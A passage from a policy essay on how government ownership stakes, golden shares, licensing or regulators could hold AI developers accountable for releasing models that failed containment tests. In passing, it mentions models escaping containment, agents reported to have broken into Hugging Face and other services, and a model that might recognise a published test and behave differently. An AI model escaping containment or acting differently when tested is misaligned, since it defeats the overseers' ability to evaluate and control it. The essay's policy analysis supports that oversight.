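| Sanders's fund, through its directors | The board, and perhaps investors | The board | The board, with public access only to the commission's own files | Investors, but not on the ground that the hold advanced the fund's goals | The commissioners |
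| Voluntary agreement | The company | The company, if officials choose to explain | The company and officials, with limited public access to government emails | Almost nobody | The official who asked |

The regulator's order is the only one of the five that a security researcher would be sure to hear about in time to point out that the test was badly designed or that 60 days was too short.

The last column makes the private routes look more accountable than they would be. Congress could ask someone in government about each hold, but only if it knew the hold had happened. Congress may look harder in 2027. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that the new Democratic majority is "definitely going to be looking into the equity stakes". If the president held the golden share himself, as he does at US Steel, Congress would have to question his staff, who often decline to testify.

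### Deciding not to act

Now suppose officials see the same result, three escapes in 20 attempts, and allow the release. They may have a good reason, such as a fix the company has already made. They may also want to avoid upsetting the company or lowering the value of the state's shares.

| Route | What the decision leaves behind | Who could question it |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing department | A written approval | Congress, and in court anyone with a concrete injury |
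| Regulator with emergency powers but no licensing | Perhaps an internal memo | Anyone can petition for a rule, but courts rarely review a refusal to act against one company |
| Golden share that requires consent to each release | A private consent letter | Congress or an auditor, if they learn of it |
| Golden share that only allows an objection | Nothing | Congress, with nothing to go on |
| State-appointed director | Board minutes, if the director raised the test | Shareholders, probably after something has gone wrong |
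| Sanders's fund | No shareholder vote, so no entry in the quarterly record | Congress, if someone tells it |
| Voluntary agreement | Nothing | Congress, with nothing to go on |

Licensing stands out because the company can't release a model without a government decision. Officials have to sign an approval before the company can release a model that failed a test, and an inquiry can find that document years later.

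Even without licensing, a regulator's failure to make a rule is easier to challenge in court than a government shareholder's failure to act. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court reviewed the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars and held that the agency's reasons did not fit the statute. The case began with a petition that the agency had to answer, whereas a shareholder could have ignored the same request.

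One weakness of a veto like Belgium's over its gas companies is that officials can approve by doing nothing, just as they can refuse by doing nothing in the case of US Steel. A veto over AI models should require officials to issue a written decision with reasons by a deadline, whether they approve or refuse.

Sanders's fund would also give officials a motive not to act on safety problems. The bill authorises yearly payments from the fund of up to 5 per cent of its average market value, mainly for cheques to the public and social programmes. At the $7 trillion given in his press release, that is up to $350 billion a year, and a safety scare that cut that value by a tenth would reduce the maximum by $35 billion. Commissioners might resist pressure to protect the payments, but voters would complain to members of Congress about smaller cheques long before anyone heard about a failed containment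 test.

### When secrecy makes people safer

Some of what officials know about a failed test should stay confidential. A detailed account of how the model escaped could help criminals copy the method. Developers also train new models partly on public text, so publishing a containment test might help a later model recognise it and behave differently. Disclosure could also put other companies at risk. According to MeriTalk, OpenAI acknowledged that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had also accessed four other services. Naming such a service before it had repaired the weakness would tell attackers where to look.

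Officials may also learn about problems sooner if they can promise confidentiality. A developer that expects its worst results to appear in the newspapers has a reason to test less, or to share less with the government.

I think these arguments are strong reasons to keep technical details secret, but they rarely justify hiding that a hold exists. Officials who believe that disclosing a hold would reveal the flaw should have to show this each time. These arguments don't favour ownership over regulation either, since regulators also handle secrets and judges can read sensitive evidence in private.

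### Repairs and what they cost

The least burdensome way to improve accountability is to require officials to put their instructions and warnings to companies in writing, as New Zealand's ministers must when they direct state enterprises. For AI developers, the rule could allow an oral warning in an emergency if a written one followed within two days. The drawback is that officials would be somewhat less candid, because they choose their words more carefully when they expect strangers to read them.

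The government could then disclose its reasons in stages. It would announce the hold at once, give the full reasons in confidence to a congressional committee, and publish them when the company had fixed the flaw or after a set period. Google's Project Zero, which looks for security flaws in software, similarly gives the maker time to fix a flaw before publishing it, normally 90 days. Officials would be tempted to extend every deadline, so someone outside the department should approve extensions. An AI model may also be harder to fix than ordinary software, so some details might have to stay secret for years.

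A legal mandate to protect the public is useful only if it is specific. Sanders's five goals would be hard to enforce, since courts order an agency to act only when the law requires a definite step. Congress could instead require the commission to seek a hold on any model that fails a named containment test, or to publish its reasons for not doing so. That would also solve much of the problem of silence. The risk is that the test would be too easy, because everyone involved would gain from an easy one. A badly designed test could also block harmless models, so outside researchers would need a way to challenge it.

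Expiry dates work better for individual holds than for the powers used to impose them. If a hold ends after 60 days unless officials renew it in writing, they have to look at the evidence again. Renewal has to be possible because the danger may last longer than 60 days, and a company might otherwise wait for the hold to end instead of fixing the model. An expiry date on the stake itself would make the government an owner for a limited time, as it was at General Motors. Sanders's fund has no such date, and under the bill it would never have to sell shares to make payments.

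Independent trustees would solve less of the problem than they seem to. The AIG trust kept politics out of the votes, but officials used other powers over the company. A president could similarly threaten a developer's export licences without the commission's help. Sanders's commissioners would be more independent than a cabinet secretary, but their chair could hire and dismiss staff outside the civil service laws, which removes one protection against a political appointee who wants to hide a bad test result. The commissioners' independence would also make it hard for voters to remove them during their five-year terms.

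A permanent inspector would probably do more good. The inspector would need access to the developer's test results and the government's messages to the company, and the power to compel testimony from former officials, which the auditors of the 2008 bailout lacked. Unlike a court, an inspector doesn't have to wait for a complaint. The inspector could check what officials did about every containment test a developer failed in a year, which would reveal decisions not to act. Congress could put this job in the Government Accountability Office, whose head the president can't dismiss. The inspector would still usually arrive after the release, and would be one more person holding secrets that could leak.

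Finally, Congress could limit how often officials make the same private demand. If they asked a second developer for a hold on the same grounds, or made a third request to the first one, they would have to propose a general rule within, say, six months. Officials could evade the limit by wording each request differently, so the inspector would have to watch for that. Rule-making is slow, so the private holds would need to stay in force while the agency wrote the rule. Congress would also have to give a regulator the authority to issue it.
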